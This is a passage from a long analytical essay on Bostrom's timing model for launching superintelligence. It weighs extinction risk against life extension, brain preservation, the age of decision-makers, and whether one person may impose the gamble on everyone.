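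The participants were less concerned when they weighed extinction against other problems. When Americans ranked eight issues, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5% but thought it would have to be 30% before prevention became society's highest priority. In an experiment, the researchers first asked some people how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it deserved top priority. This lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5% but didn't significantly change how people divided resources between extinction and other issues.

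All this suggests that many people have a V of decades, not centuries. The evidence is weak, because how someone ranks government priorities may have little to do with what they would give up themselves.

### Outcomes worse than death

Some of Bostrom's critics think his model's most serious omission is the possibility of fates worse than death. They mainly fear that a few powerful people would control the AI and keep everyone else in permanent servitude, with no way to resist and perhaps no way to die.

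A sceptic can reply that rulers have usually enslaved people for their labour, and that human labour would be worthless to anyone who owned machines that did everything better. Owners who were selfish but not cruel might keep everyone else comfortable, because it would cost them almost nothing. The critics answer that some people enjoy domination for its own sake, and that nothing would restrain cruel owners. One critic points to how humans treat the animals in their power. The historical comparison is imperfect, and the loss of an economic motive makes servitude less likely, but it doesn't rule it out.

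Even a small probability could matter a great deal. Let w be the probability that a launch leads to inescapable servitude for 1,400 years, and let each of those years be k times as bad as an ordinary year is good. Launching beats never launching when

x + (1 + k) × w < 97.1%

where x is the extinction risk as before. The table gives the highest value of w at which launching is still worthwhile.

| How bad a year of servitude is | Extinction risk 5% | Extinction risk 50% |
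|---|---|---|
| As bad as an ordinary year is good | 46% | 24% |
| Ten times as bad | 8.4% | 4.3% |
| A hundred times as bad | 0.9% | 0.5% |

A person who puts the extinction risk at 5% and doesn't discount would need an enormous V to refuse a launch because of extinction alone. But they should refuse if there is a 1% chance of spending 1,400 years in a state a hundred times as bad as ordinary life is good. Such outcomes are therefore a stronger selfish objection to the gamble than extinction is. They happen to the person deciding, so the objection doesn't depend on concern for posterity.

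The figures are so extreme because people could live so long after the launch. The medicine that could give them centuries of happiness could also keep them alive through centuries of misery. If servitude ended after the ordinary 40 years, a person facing a 5% extinction risk could accept a 72% chance of the version that is ten times as bad. If people could always choose to die, servitude could be little worse for them than an early death. The critics' argument therefore depends on servitude being inescapable as well as terrible, and it is very hard to say how likely that is.

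The few people who controlled the AI would have no reason to fear servitude under it, so their break-even risk would be higher than everyone else's.

### If a misaligned AI spares people

Bostrom points out that a misaligned AI might not kill everyone, which raises the chance of misalignment that the woman of forty could accept. The increase is small if survivors get only their ordinary 40 years. If half of all misaligned launches spared everyone on those terms, her limit would rise from 97.1% to 98.6%.

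The correction matters much more to someone who cares about humanity's survival. With V at 1,400, the highest acceptable chance of misalignment would rise from 49% to 65%, because half of the failures would no longer cause human extinction.

An AI might also kill most people but not all. Bostrom says that x can stand for the expected share of the population that dies. The woman's own chance of survival is 3% whether 97% of people are certain to die or there is a 97% chance that everyone will. But in the first case about 240 million people would be left, and they might rebuild. Someone with a high V should much prefer the first case, while the woman might dread it more, since if she survived she would probably have lost nearly everyone she loved.

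Surviving a misaligned AI is better than being killed by it only if life afterwards is worth living. Suppose there is a 20% chance of misalignment. If every misaligned AI killed everyone, launching would give 1,120 expected years. If half of misaligned AIs let people live out their ordinary lives, that total would rise by only four years. If one in ten misaligned AIs instead kept people alive for 1,400 years in conditions ten times as bad as ordinary life is good, and the rest killed everyone, the total would fall from 1,120 by 280 years.

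## Does cryonics or brain preservation remove the reason to hurry?

In the timing model, a self-interested person's main reason to hurry is that they might die while other people are making superintelligence safer. Brain preservation could weaken that reason, because someone who died before the launch would have their brain stored in the hope that later technology could revive them. They might then lose only part of the long life that a successful launch would bring.

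Nobody has yet revived a preserved person. The evidence is about how much of a brain the methods keep and whether that would be enough to revive someone.

### Two ways to keep a brain

In cryonics, a team cools a person's body after legal death, replaces the blood with a kind of antifreeze and stores the body in liquid nitrogen at −196 °C. The antifreeze is meant to prevent ice crystals, which would crush the cells. With enough of it, the tissue sets like glass below about −130 °C, a process called vitrification. Song and Dever, in *Brain Freeze*, give the rule that every 10 °C of cooling halves the speed of chemical reactions. By that rule, storage in liquid nitrogen slows decay about ten million times, so damage that takes a minute in a warm brain would take about 20 years.

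The other method is chemical fixation. Technicians pump an aldehyde, a chemical related to formaldehyde, through the blood vessels to link proteins together and hold them in place. Aurelia Song and the cryobiologist Greg Fahy combined the two methods in aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, which fixes the brain before adding antifreeze and cooling it.

Both methods aim to preserve the connections between neurons, and the molecules at those connections, because most neuroscientists think long-term memories are stored there. Neither preserves the brain's electrical activity, but people can survive a temporary loss of it. Surgeons sometimes cool a patient and stop the heart for half an hour, long enough for electrical activity to cease, and patients routinely recover. *Structural brain preservation* (2024), a review of the field, adds that very recent memories would probably be lost.

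Fixation keeps structure better, but it uses toxic chemicals, so nobody expects the cells to work again. Revival would probably mean scanning the brain and running a copy of it on a computer, called whole brain emulation. The biologist João Pedro de Magalhães objects in *Huge leap for brain preservation* that even a perfect copy of his mind "would still be a different entity". On Parfit's view this might not matter much, since the copy would share his memories and character. On McMahan's view the copy would be somebody else, because it would not have his brain, and the preserved person would gain nothing.

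### What survives in animals

The Brain Preservation Foundation offered prizes for preserving a whole mammal brain down to its synapses, the junctions between neurons. Song and Fahy won the first in 2016 with a rabbit brain and the second in 2018 with a pig brain. The foundation's co-founder, the neuroscientist Ken Hayworth, had set up the prizes to challenge cryonics companies. After five years the companies had not met the standard even under laboratory conditions, and in 2015 Hayworth said he wished they would stop selling their services until they could.

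Song's company, Nectome, has since tried to make the method work under the conditions of a real death. In 2026 her team reported on pigs whose hearts had stopped. When they began the preservation soon enough, they could see intact membranes and synapses under an electron microscope and trace neurons in three dimensions, according to Future Timeline (2026). They did not recover any brain activity or memory. *Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation* (2026), a blog post about the work, puts the limit at about 14 minutes after cardiac arrest. After that, clots and swelling block the small blood vessels and keep the chemicals from reaching the whole brain.

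The 14-minute limit is severe. In *Nectome*, a sympathetic account of the company, Harms thinks that most cryonics clients wait more than a day between legal death and preservation. He advises people to plan an assisted death beside the facility. Oregon allows assisted death only for people expected to live less than six months. Someone who dies suddenly would probably miss the limit, and someone with dementia might lose most of their memories long before qualifying. Sudden death and dementia are two of the most likely ways for the woman of forty to die.

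The evidence for cooling brains without fixation is more mixed. *Honey, I shrunk the brain*, a critical reading of a 2026 preprint, describes well-preserved synapses but also neurons that "exploded" when researchers washed the antifreeze out too quickly. The researchers report a remedy but haven't published the data. Their human evidence comes from one brain, which a lack of blood flow had already damaged.

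Only very simple animals have been shown to keep memories after revival. Researchers trained nematode worms, then vitrified and rewarmed them, and the worms still behaved as trained. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, which one of those researchers co-wrote, notes that nobody has independently repeated the experiment, and that a worm has about 300 neurons while a person has about 86 billion.

### What neuroscientists and doctors expect

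Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists, 33 of them specialists in how the brain stores memories. They asked about a hypothetical brain preserved perfectly by the combined method. The median estimate was a 41% chance that it would hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. On the harder question of whether someone could in theory build an emulation that reproduced the original's memories, the median was 40%, or 62% if researchers had also recorded the living brain's activity.

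Answers to the first question clustered around 75% and around 10%, so relatively few people gave an answer near the median. The memory specialists were more doubtful than the others, with a median of 30% against 50%, although the difference was not statistically significant. Only 12% of the specialists and 7% of the others whom the researchers contacted replied. Kendziorra works for a foundation that promotes preservation, but the invitation said only that the survey was about memory, which should have limited the number of enthusiasts it attracted.

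Doctors are less hopeful. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (2026), by the same researchers, surveyed 334 American physicians about a patient preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest, whose brain scans and biopsies showed intact structure down to the synapses. The median physician gave a 25.5% chance that enough of the patient's memory and personality remained for revival to be possible, even in the distant future.

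These are estimates of whether a well-preserved brain would contain the person, so a real customer's chance of revival must be lower. Suppose the woman of forty has a 50% chance of good preservation when she dies, a 40% chance that the structure is enough, and a 50% chance that the storage lasts and somebody revives her. Her overall chance is 10%. *how likely is brain preservation to work*, a post by one of the survey's authors, warns that such probabilities are strongly linked, because each depends on whether the basic idea is sound. Someone sure that it is should therefore raise several of these figures together.

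### Adding revival to the timing model

Let c be the chance that someone who dies during the wait will be revived after a successful launch and get the same 1,400 years as everyone else. A death during the wait now costs only 1 − c of the prize, so a year's gain from safety work balances a year's loss from deaths when

rp + m1 = m0(1 − c)(1 − p)

and the launch threshold becomes

p = (m0(1 − c) − m1) / (m0(1 − c) + r)

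The table assumes that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

| Chance of revival (c) | Launch threshold | Years for the risk to fall there from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19% | 9.4 |
| 10% | 17% | 10.2 |
| 25% | 15% | 11.7 |
| 40% | 12% | 13.6 |
| 75% | 5% | 21.9 |

If c is 40%, the neuroscientists' estimate, the average person would wait about four years longer and launch at a 12% risk instead of 19%. If c is 10%, which is more realistic, they would wait less than a year longer. Preservation removes the reason to hurry completely only if c is above 97%, because then the small chance of dying for good during a year's wait matters less than the extra year of life.

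The formula covers people who are still alive at the time of the decision. People already in storage don't age, so they would prefer to wait for an even safer launch. If their interests also counted in the decision, and c were 40%, the best wait would be about 15 years and the risk at launch about 10%.

The man in his late eighties has more to gain from preservation because he is much more likely to die during the wait. Without it, he would launch at any risk below 61%. A 40% chance of revival lowers that threshold to 48%, so he would no longer launch today at a 50% risk. But he would gain almost nothing by waiting, and with a 25% chance of revival he would still launch immediately.

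A LessWrong commenter asked Bostrom why the paper never mentions brain preservation. The commenter thought it absurd to launch immediately at a 50% risk, with safety improving by 1% a year, if a superintelligence could probably recover people from preserved brains. Launching at once gives the average person 700 expected years. Waiting until the risk was almost gone would give them their ordinary 40 years, plus 1,400 more if they were recovered, which is better if the chance of recovery is above about 47%. So the commenter is right if recovery is probable, but the wait would last centuries. Bostrom replied to the comment's complaint about the 1,400-year figure but not to this point.

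Someone who expects a superintelligence to reverse ageing and regrow lost neurons can't easily argue that it couldn't restore a well-preserved brain. Their c should therefore be fairly high, provided the preservation goes well.

### The consistency test

Another LessWrong commenter pointed out that if you replace the probability of doom in Bostrom's argument with the probability that cryonics fails, you get a good argument for cryonics, which doesn't risk killing everyone else. Anyone who would accept a high risk of extinction for a small chance of a very long life should therefore sign up for preservation first.

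A person who launches at a 97% risk gives up 40 years of life for a 3% chance of 1,400. Preservation begins after death, so someone who chooses it gives up only money, and each percentage point of c adds 14 years to their life expectancy. Harms reports that Nectome charged as little as $20,000 until the end of April 2026 and described this as a 92% discount, which implies a full price of about $250,000. If a year of life is worth $250,000, as in Jones's calculations, the full price is worth paying for a one in 1,400 chance of revival.

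Few people have bought cryonics. According to the physician survey, several hundred people are in storage worldwide and thousands more have signed up. Harms estimates that the two largest organisations, Alcor and the Cryonics Institute, have each preserved about 250 people over some fifty years, and that fewer than 50 people a year are preserved worldwide, which is less than one in every million deaths.

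Impatience can explain some of these refusals. The median neuroscientist expected the first human brain emulation around 2125. At a 3% discount rate, 1,400 years that begin in 2125 are worth less than two years today, so the chance of revival would have to be about 5% to justify paying $20,000 and about 60% to justify paying $250,000. Someone this impatient can consistently refuse preservation and still accept a 40% risk of extinction for a launch today. Impatience doesn't explain the refusal if someone discounts the future because their memories and character will change, since a stored brain wouldn't change.

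Bostrom accepted that progress in cryonics would be a good way to make a longer wait worthwhile. He thought there was "at least a somewhat decent chance" that existing methods are good enough and have been for decades. But he considered the social obstacles formidable and pointed out that hardly anyone uses these methods. He added that preservation is less attractive because it interrupts a person's life with other people, and that civilisation might be destroyed or badly damaged before superintelligence arrives.

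Few people sign up for preservation, which is a good reason to leave it out of a calculation for everyone now alive. Even if one person in ten arranged to be preserved, each with a 40% chance of revival, the average c would be only 4% and the launch threshold 18%. But low uptake doesn't resolve the consistency test, which is about what one person should do, because the woman of forty can sign up whether or not her neighbours do. If she won't, she should ask whether she wants a very long life enough to accept a large risk of dying for it.

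Her refusal might still come from the obstacles Bostrom describes. More than half of Slevin's cancer patients said they would accept harsh chemotherapy for a 1% chance of cure, but that is a treatment ordinary hospitals provide. Preservation is unfamiliar, and people have to arrange it themselves, sometimes against the wishes of relatives. Doctors may be less of an obstacle than Bostrom supposes, since 49% in the physician survey were comfortable with patients choosing preservation and 30% were uncomfortable. Because of the other obstacles, low uptake is weak evidence that people don't want longer lives, and those obstacles could shrink if preservation became cheaper and better known.

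The break in a person's life is a real loss. Someone revived in 2125 might know nobody, and their skills would be useless. If this made the later life half as good, a 40% chance of revival would count as 20%, and the launch threshold would be 15% instead of 12%. But this objection is odd coming from someone who values a life of 1,400 years, because anyone who lived that long would also see the world they grew up in disappear, although they would have time to adjust.

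The danger of collapse is a stronger reply. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could end the storage of preserved people. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a collapse that destroys the chance of the long life for everyone, living or stored. The launch threshold is then 24% without preservation and 19% with a 40% chance of revival. Preservation still favours waiting, but the risk of collapse offsets its effect, leaving the threshold where it was with neither. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, the threshold with preservation would be about 13%. Bostrom's reply therefore depends on how unstable the world would be without superintelligence, which he doesn't estimate.

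Another commenter on the same post also found cryonics unconvincing as an alternative, doubting that any organisation could run it well for many decades without a catastrophe. One of Bostrom's critics replied that people who did without advanced AI would soon develop safer technologies and learn to govern themselves better, but neither the critic nor the commenter offered much evidence.

### What preserved people would depend on

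Preserved people depend on others to keep topping up the liquid nitrogen, to pay for it, and eventually to choose to revive them. According to *Swiss public attitudes to human cryopreservation* (2026), the oldest provider has operated for 53 years. If the first human emulation came in 2125, that provider would have to last roughly another century, and reviving large numbers of people might take much longer.

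The law also limits how well preservation can work. Researchers get the best results in animals by starting under deep anaesthesia, before the heart stops. According to the physician survey, no country is known to allow this for people, even those who have chosen an assisted death, because it might count as killing them. Of the physicians surveyed, 44% would allow it for people who have chosen an assisted death and 29% would not.

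Preservation also gives no protection against a failed launch. If a superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to maintain the storage or revive the people in it. The formula therefore counts c only after a successful launch. For the same reason, preserved people have as much interest in safety as the living. Even a misaligned AI that let the living finish their ordinary lives might never revive the people in storage, since it would have no particular reason to.

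Someone could also be revived into a world where life was worse than death. A living person who saw such a world coming might be able to avoid it, but a preserved person would have no warning and could not change their mind.

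## Do older decision-makers accept more risk?

Self-interest should make old people more willing than young people to launch a dangerous superintelligence, because they have less time to wait for a safer one. The heads of the leading AI companies are mostly in their forties and fifties, while the presidents of the United States, Russia and China are all over seventy. If they cared only about their own survival, the presidents would want superintelligence within a few years and the company heads would want to wait a decade or two. Researchers have studied how ordinary people, politicians and chief executives take risks as they age, but mostly with very different gambles.

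### What self-interest predicts at each age

Bostrom's timing model uses an average death rate of 2.5% a year, but its launch threshold can also be worked out for one person. If h is their chance of dying within a year at their present age, the threshold is

(h − m1) / (h + r)

where r is again the rate of safety progress and m1 the death rate after a successful launch. The formula still works when h rises with age, because the extinction risk keeps falling while the threshold keeps rising, so they meet only once.

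The table uses rounded death rates for rich countries and assumes that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The waits account for death rates rising with age.

| Age | Chance of dying within a year | Launch threshold today | Best wait if the risk is now 50% | Risk at that launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 23 years | 4% |
| 40 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 19 years | 7% |
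| 50 | 0.4% | 3% | 14 years | 11% |
| 60 | 1% | 8% | 11 years | 16% |
| 70 | 2% | 15% | 7 years | 25% |
| 80 | 5% | 32% | 3 years | 38% |
| 90 | 15% | 58% | none | 50% |

For the youngest adults the threshold is practically zero, because their death rate is already the one Bostrom assumes for life after a launch. A launch this year could only reduce their chance of surviving the year.

Using an average death rate therefore makes the best wait for young people look much too short. Bostrom's formula gives a young adult with 60 years left a best wait of about 13 years, because it spreads their risk of death evenly over their whole future and so gives them a 1.7% chance of dying next year. With death rates from the life table, the best wait for a thirty-year-old is 23 years. For the woman of forty, launching today would give her a 50% chance of reaching the long life. Waiting 9.4 years, which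 is best for the average person, would raise that to about 79%, and waiting 19 years, which is best for her, would raise it to 86%.

An eighty-year-old's best wait is less than three years, which gives them about a 53% chance of reaching the long life. If the launch came on the forty-year-old's preferred date, that chance would fall to about 5%.

If people wanted a better life as well as a longer one, the risk thresholds for young and old would be closer together. With a 3% discount rate and a life after the launch twice as good as life now, the threshold is 11% at thirty and 35% at eighty. With a life ten times as good, it is 20% at thirty and 42% at eighty. So young people who are poor or unhappy could reasonably want an early launch, but mainly to improve their lives rather than to avoid dying.

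### A conflict between generations

The person who stated the selfish case on LessWrong in 2023 wanted AGI to arrive at the last moment that would still save them and the people close to them, and noted that this moment depends on age. Most people now alive would survive a launch together or die together, so the writer saw little conflict of interest except between the young and the old. In a powerful enough political system, people would negotiate the date by choosing a cut-off age, and those above it would die before life-extending medicine arrived.

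Suppose the choice is between launching today at a 50% risk and launching in twenty years at 6%. By the death rates in the table, people up to their early sixties would prefer to wait and older people would prefer to launch. The writer thought nobody could fairly compensate the people left behind, whereas the two sides in a pension dispute can split the money. The losers might try to build AGI on their own, though the writer doubted they would have the resources.

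The delay in that example matters a great deal. Another online argument offers a choice between AGI today with a 50% risk of extinction and AGI in seventy years with a 1% risk. Its author thinks a selfish 55-year-old might sensibly choose AGI today, because the alternative is perhaps 15 to 50 more years of life. Nearly everyone alive would do better with that choice if they counted only their own years. About half the people in a rich country live to their mid-eighties, so only children and younger teenagers have an even chance of being alive in seventy years. A seventy-year delay therefore mostly creates a conflict between the living and future generations, which is the conflict the author was describing. The conflict between young and old appears when the dates are close enough for many of the living to reach both.

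It is hard to tell by asking people whether they hold such views. The LessWrong writer met distrust or hostility when raising the idea in person, and suspected that many people believed it secretly or without admitting it to themselves. Bostrom adds that people of different ages may have different beliefs about how dangerous AI is or how good life would be afterwards, so a poll finding old people more cautious than young ones would not show what they thought was good for them. One commenter on the LessWrong post did not want their own life expectancy to affect the timing at all, and thought most decent people would give up their lives to save their civilisation.

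Family ties also narrow the gap between the risks that older and younger people would accept. Suppose an eighty-year-old cares about one young grandchild as much as about themselves. The death rate that matters is then the average of the two, about 2.5%, and the launch threshold falls from 32% to 19%. With two grandchildren it falls to 14%. Likewise, caring about an older relative raises a younger person's threshold. A fifty-year-old who cares as much about her eighty-year-old mother as about herself would have a threshold of 20% instead of 3%.

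Bostrom thinks these two effects might roughly cancel out across the population. They would if the young cared about the old as much as the old care about the young. Most grandparents would probably give up more for a grandchild than they would want the grandchild to give up for them, so concern for family seems more likely to favour waiting overall. That concern could offset much of an older decision-maker's selfish reason to hurry.

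### How willingness to take risks changes with age

The best evidence on ordinary people shows that they become more cautious as they get older. *Risk Attitudes Across the Life Course* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2015) uses two surveys that question the same households repeatedly. The Dutch survey, with about 35,000 responses between 1993 and 2011, asked how far people agreed with six statements about investing, such as being willing to risk losing money for a chance to gain some. The German survey, with about 121,000 responses between 2004 and 2011, asked people to rate their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10.

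In both countries, willingness to take risks fell by about 0.023 standard deviations with each year of age (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary). Ten years of ageing lowered it by about half the gap between men and women. The decline was steady until about 65 and then slowed. The researchers estimate that a society whose median age rose by ten years would have about 6% less self-employment and 2.5% less investment in shares, if nothing else changed.

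The effect of ageing is difficult to separate from the effect of being born at a particular time. Someone who was seventy in 2005 was born in 1935, and a childhood in wartime might have made them cautious for life. A person's age and the year of the survey determine their year of birth, so no statistical method can estimate the effects of age, survey year and birth year without an extra assumption. The study assumed that the year of the survey mattered mainly through the state of the economy, and used economic growth to represent it. It also followed the same individuals over time, which removes differences between generations. The decline was similar in Germany and smaller in the Netherlands, but significant in both.

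Older people might also have given cautious answers because everyday risks are greater for them. The researchers therefore looked at a separate German sample who chose between lotteries with real money and stated odds, and found a similar pattern by age.

Participants in the lottery study said how often they thought about the future one, five and ten years ahead when making decisions. If older people were cautious because they had less future to plan for, controlling for these answers should have weakened the effect of age, but when Dohmen and colleagues did so, the pattern was virtually identical. However, thinking often about the next ten years is different from expecting to live through them, and Dohmen and colleagues point out that most people in their main surveys were well under sixty and had many years left. The result makes it less likely that planning horizons explain the caution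 of the middle-aged, but it is weak evidence about people in their eighties.

Older people have a greater incentive to gamble, but a more cautious temperament could cancel it out. The power form of utility gives a rough idea of how much more cautious they would have to be when choosing between launching now and never launching. With an exponent of 0.74, a thirty-year-old with 50 years left would break even at an extinction risk of 92%, and an eighty-year-old with nine years left at 98%. The eighty-year-old would accept less risk than the thirty-year-old only if their exponent had dropped below about 0.49. The surveys don't show whether that happens, because a rating from 0 to 10 doesn't convert into an exponent.

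The surveys also cover only risks whose rewards come gradually. Someone who borrows to buy shares or starts a business at eighty may not live to enjoy the profits, and has little time to recover from a loss. A short life expectancy is a good reason to avoid such risks, but a reason to accept more risk from superintelligence, because the reward is more time to live and a successful launch would give the old as much of it as the young. A purely selfish person could therefore become more careful with money as they aged and more willing to gamble on rejuvenation.

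### Political leaders

Deciding to start a war is more like deciding to launch a risky AI than making an investment is, because one person's decision can put millions of lives at risk. Horowitz, McDermott and Stam studied more than 100,000 pairs of states between 1875 and 2002 in *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations* (2005). In general, the older a state's leader was, the more likely the state was to start a militarised dispute and to escalate it. The effect of age was strongest in regimes between democracy and autocracy. In personalist regimes, where power rests with one ruler, conflict became relatively less likely as the leader aged.

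*Why Leaders Fight* (2015), a later book by Horowitz, Stam and Cali Ellis, extended this work to more than 2,400 leaders. According to Serwer's (2016) review, *He Who Lets Slip the Dogs of War*, the book lists older age as a risk factor for starting wars.

These results may not show that age makes leaders reckless, because countries don't choose their leaders at random. Voters who expect a war may prefer an older candidate, so the danger could explain the leader's age rather than the reverse. In support of this, Spisak (2012), in *The General Age of Leadership*, found in experiments that people preferred the faces of older leaders during conflicts between groups, and that altering the faces of American presidential candidates to look older or younger strongly affected who won. Old leaders have also usually held office for longer, and an autocrat who feels secure may be more willing to start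 a dispute whatever his age.

*Leader age and international conflict* (Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager, 2024) compares countries after very close elections between candidates of very different ages. Who wins such an election is almost a matter of chance, so countries that elected the older candidate should otherwise be similar to those that elected the younger one. Countries where the older candidate won were much less likely to get into military conflicts. The difference was larger in well-established democracies, and in presidential systems where the president's party also controlled the legislature, which suggests that a leader's age matters more when the leader has more freedom to act.

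This is better evidence about democracies than the earlier correlation, and it agrees with research showing that crime and aggression decline throughout adult life. But it can't isolate the effect of age, because a candidate who is twenty years older than their opponent probably also has more experience, and may belong to a different party or want different policies. Bertoli and Hazlett, in *Seeing Like a District*, explain what such comparisons of close elections can and cannot establish about a leader's characteristics. The safest reading is that electing the older candidate makes war less likely, for reasons that may include age.

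Neither line of research measures the fear of death. Starting a war seldom makes a leader live longer, and an old leader who starts one may want a place in history before he dies rather than a longer life. A leader who cares about his legacy would have a strong reason not to risk extinction, since nobody would be left to remember him.

A study of Italian mayors comes closer to showing how a shorter future changes behaviour. In *Old and Young Politicians*, Alesina, Cassidy and Troiano studied political budget cycles, in which governments adjust spending or taxes before an election to win votes. Among mayors who could stand again, younger ones did this more often than older ones. The researchers think this is probably because young mayors expect a longer career and so have more to gain from winning. How long a career politicians expect does seem to affect their behaviour. But an AI leader who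 expected to retire soon might act differently from one who expected to die soon, and these studies don't separate the two effects.

### Chief executives

Companies resemble AI laboratories more than governments do, and most evidence on companies links age to caution. Matthew Serfling found in *CEO age and the riskiness of corporate policies* (2014) that the share prices of American companies with older chief executives fluctuated less. Older chief executives also spent less on research and development and ran more diversified businesses. When they bought other companies, they were more likely to choose ones in different industries.

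In *The acquisitiveness of youth* (2013), Soojin Yim found that a company whose chief executive was twenty years older was about 30% less likely to announce an acquisition. This may be because large acquisitions tend to bring the chief executive a permanent pay rise, which a forty-five-year-old can expect to collect for much longer than a sixty-five-year-old. The effect of age was strongest where the expected pay rise was large, and disappeared where it was small. Yim also tested whether companies that like acquisitions simply hire younger chief executives, and concluded that this did not explain her results.

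Dirk Jenter and Katharina Lewellen, in *CEO Preferences and Acquisitions* (2015), found that companies were much more likely to be sold when their chief executive was close to 65. Chief executives usually lose their jobs in a takeover, but they lose far less if they were about to retire. The chance of dying doesn't jump at 65, so a sudden change in sales at that age must come from career incentives.

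Selection effects complicate all this research. Chief executives who took big risks and failed were mostly dismissed before they grew old, so those who remain may always have been careful. Boards may also prefer older people for stable businesses and younger ones for fast-growing companies. Even so, the studies suggest that executives think of the time they have left mainly in terms of how long they will keep earning.

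An AI company's chief executive who launched superintelligence successfully might gain great wealth, fame and power almost at once, and then have centuries to enjoy them. Yim's explanation for the caution of older executives would then no longer apply, because a successful launch would give them a long future. Unless a competitor might launch first, young executives would have less reason to hurry, since they could expect to live long enough for a later, safer launch.

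### Does a shorter life expectancy change what people do?

To measure how mortality motivates people, researchers need to compare people who differ in how long they expect to live but are otherwise alike. Huntington's disease, an inherited, fatal brain disease, allows this comparison. Each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the gene, and symptoms usually begin in middle age. In *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments* (2013), Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey compared people from affected families who learned they carried the gene with those who learned they did not. The carriers, who expected shorter lives, completed less education and job training.

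This is good evidence that people adjust their plans to how long they expect to live, since chance decided who inherited the gene. The adjustment was also sensible, because the benefits of a degree come slowly. But the study concerns young people who gave up a gradual benefit, while an old leader would be seeking a sudden one. The cancer patients who accepted harsh chemotherapy for a 1% chance of cure are closer to the leader's position, though they risked only their own lives.

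Overall, this research gives little support to the fear that old leaders would rush to launch superintelligence to save themselves. It can't rule this out, because no ordinary decision offers an old person centuries of extra life. People respond to how much time they have left, so the more seriously a leader took the prospect of rejuvenation, the less their past caution would help predict their choice.

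### The people deciding about AI

Some of the most powerful old men in the world are interested in living longer. In September 2025 a live microphone picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, both 72, talking as they walked to a military parade in Beijing. Through his interpreter, Putin talked about replacing human organs again and again so that people could grow younger, and perhaps even become immortal. Xi answered that some people predicted a lifespan of 150 within this century, the same figure Amodei gives for what AI could achieve. Putin later confirmed that they had discussed the subject.

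If the risk were 50% today and fell by a tenth each year, an average person of their age would want to wait about five years and launch superintelligence at a risk of just under 30%. That would be alarming if a leader cared only about himself. But the two men were talking about biotechnology and transplants, and a leader who expects medicine to extend his life needs superintelligence less. The research on disputes between states also found that leaders of personalist regimes, which Putin is usually thought to run, became relatively less likely to start conflicts as they aged.

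Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, a company that aims to add ten healthy years to human life, according to MIT Technology Review. In 2018 the same magazine reported that he had paid a $10,000 deposit to join the waiting list of Nectome, a brain preservation company. Under the timing model, success at either company should make him more patient.

Amodei has a more personal reason to hurry. His father died in 2006 of a rare illness, and within a few years doctors found a much better treatment. Amodei has said that this is why he understands the harm done by delays in medical progress, and why he gets angry when people call him a "doomer". Someone who lost a parent this way might well give more weight to the deaths that happen during a pause.

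Yet in September 2026 Amodei asked the industry to slow down. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, agree on the pace of development, and support cooperation between countries. Altman agreed that the pace needed controlling and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to the news agency ANI. Both men were in their early forties. If a tenth of the remaining risk is removed each year, an average person of that age has a launch threshold of 1% to 2%, so on a purely selfish calculation they were right to want more time unless they thought the risk was already that low.

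Their age does not necessarily explain the calls. Many people who care about future generations had also wanted a slowdown for years, and a company may ask for a common pace because it fears being overtaken if it slows down alone. Both companies had also spent years racing to build more capable systems before the calls, which fits less well with a selfish wish for safety. In 2025 Amodei put the chance of things going really badly with AI at 25%. That covers more than extinction, but if it were the extinction risk, an average man of 43 would do best to wait about 14 years.

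A selfish person could still have joined the race for two reasons. He might have thought that somebody else would launch anyway, and that he could only affect whether a more careful company was in front. Or he might have accepted Bostrom's advice to hurry towards AGI and slow down once it was close, which would make it consistent to race first and ask for a slower pace later. Neither reason depends much on his age. A seventy-year-old would have had the same rivals, though he would have wanted a shorter pause at the end.

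## Does a gamble that is rational for one person justify imposing it on everyone?

A leader who launched superintelligence to save his own life would also stake the lives of about eight billion other people. The gamble may raise their life expectancy too, compared with never launching, but in the earlier examples most people would gain more by waiting for a safer launch. Even if the gamble did improve everyone's prospects, imposing it might still be wrong, just as it is wrong for a surgeon to operate on a patient without asking even when the operation improves the patient's odds.

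### The case for counting only the living

The strongest argument for the person-affecting view is that particular people will die because of delay. One of Bostrom's defenders on LessWrong pointed out that these people include the site's readers, their parents and the rest of their families, and said the community avoids giving these deaths serious weight. He would consider himself harmed if somebody prevented the development of a cure and he then died of cancer, whatever they called it.

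An opponent replied that failing to help people is different from harming them. A cancer patient can sue the factory that released the carcinogen, but not a scientist who retired a year before she would have found the cure. The defender answered that a government banning AI research is more like a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating than like the retired scientist. This describes a ban fairly, but the comparison works only if the operation endangers only the patient. If it had a one-in-five chance of killing everyone in the hospital, most people would want the surgeon stopped.

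The same defender objected that the impersonal view makes living people almost worthless. If more than 10^23 people might exist in the future, the eight billion alive now are a negligible share of any total. In the earlier example with no other dangers, that view implied waiting about 170 years, longer than anyone now alive would survive.

Bostrom adds that the person-affecting view is already broader than the one governments use. Voters give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, and relatively little even to living people in other countries. Governments also run up debts for future generations to repay. A critic answered that caring less about future people is different from not caring whether there are any. He was confident that almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone now alive went on to live happily. Both may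 be right, since people can neglect future generations in their budgets and still be horrified at the thought of there being none. But what governments usually do is weak evidence of what they ought to do, especially when a mistake would be irreversible.

### One view among several

Bostrom defends working out a view he wouldn't endorse on its own by saying that it might form a "caucus" in a moral parliament. In this approach, someone unsure which ethical theory is true imagines a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, then acts on what the delegates would agree to. This avoids a problem with simple averaging, in which a theory that counts 10^23 future people could outweigh all the others even if it was very unlikely to be true.

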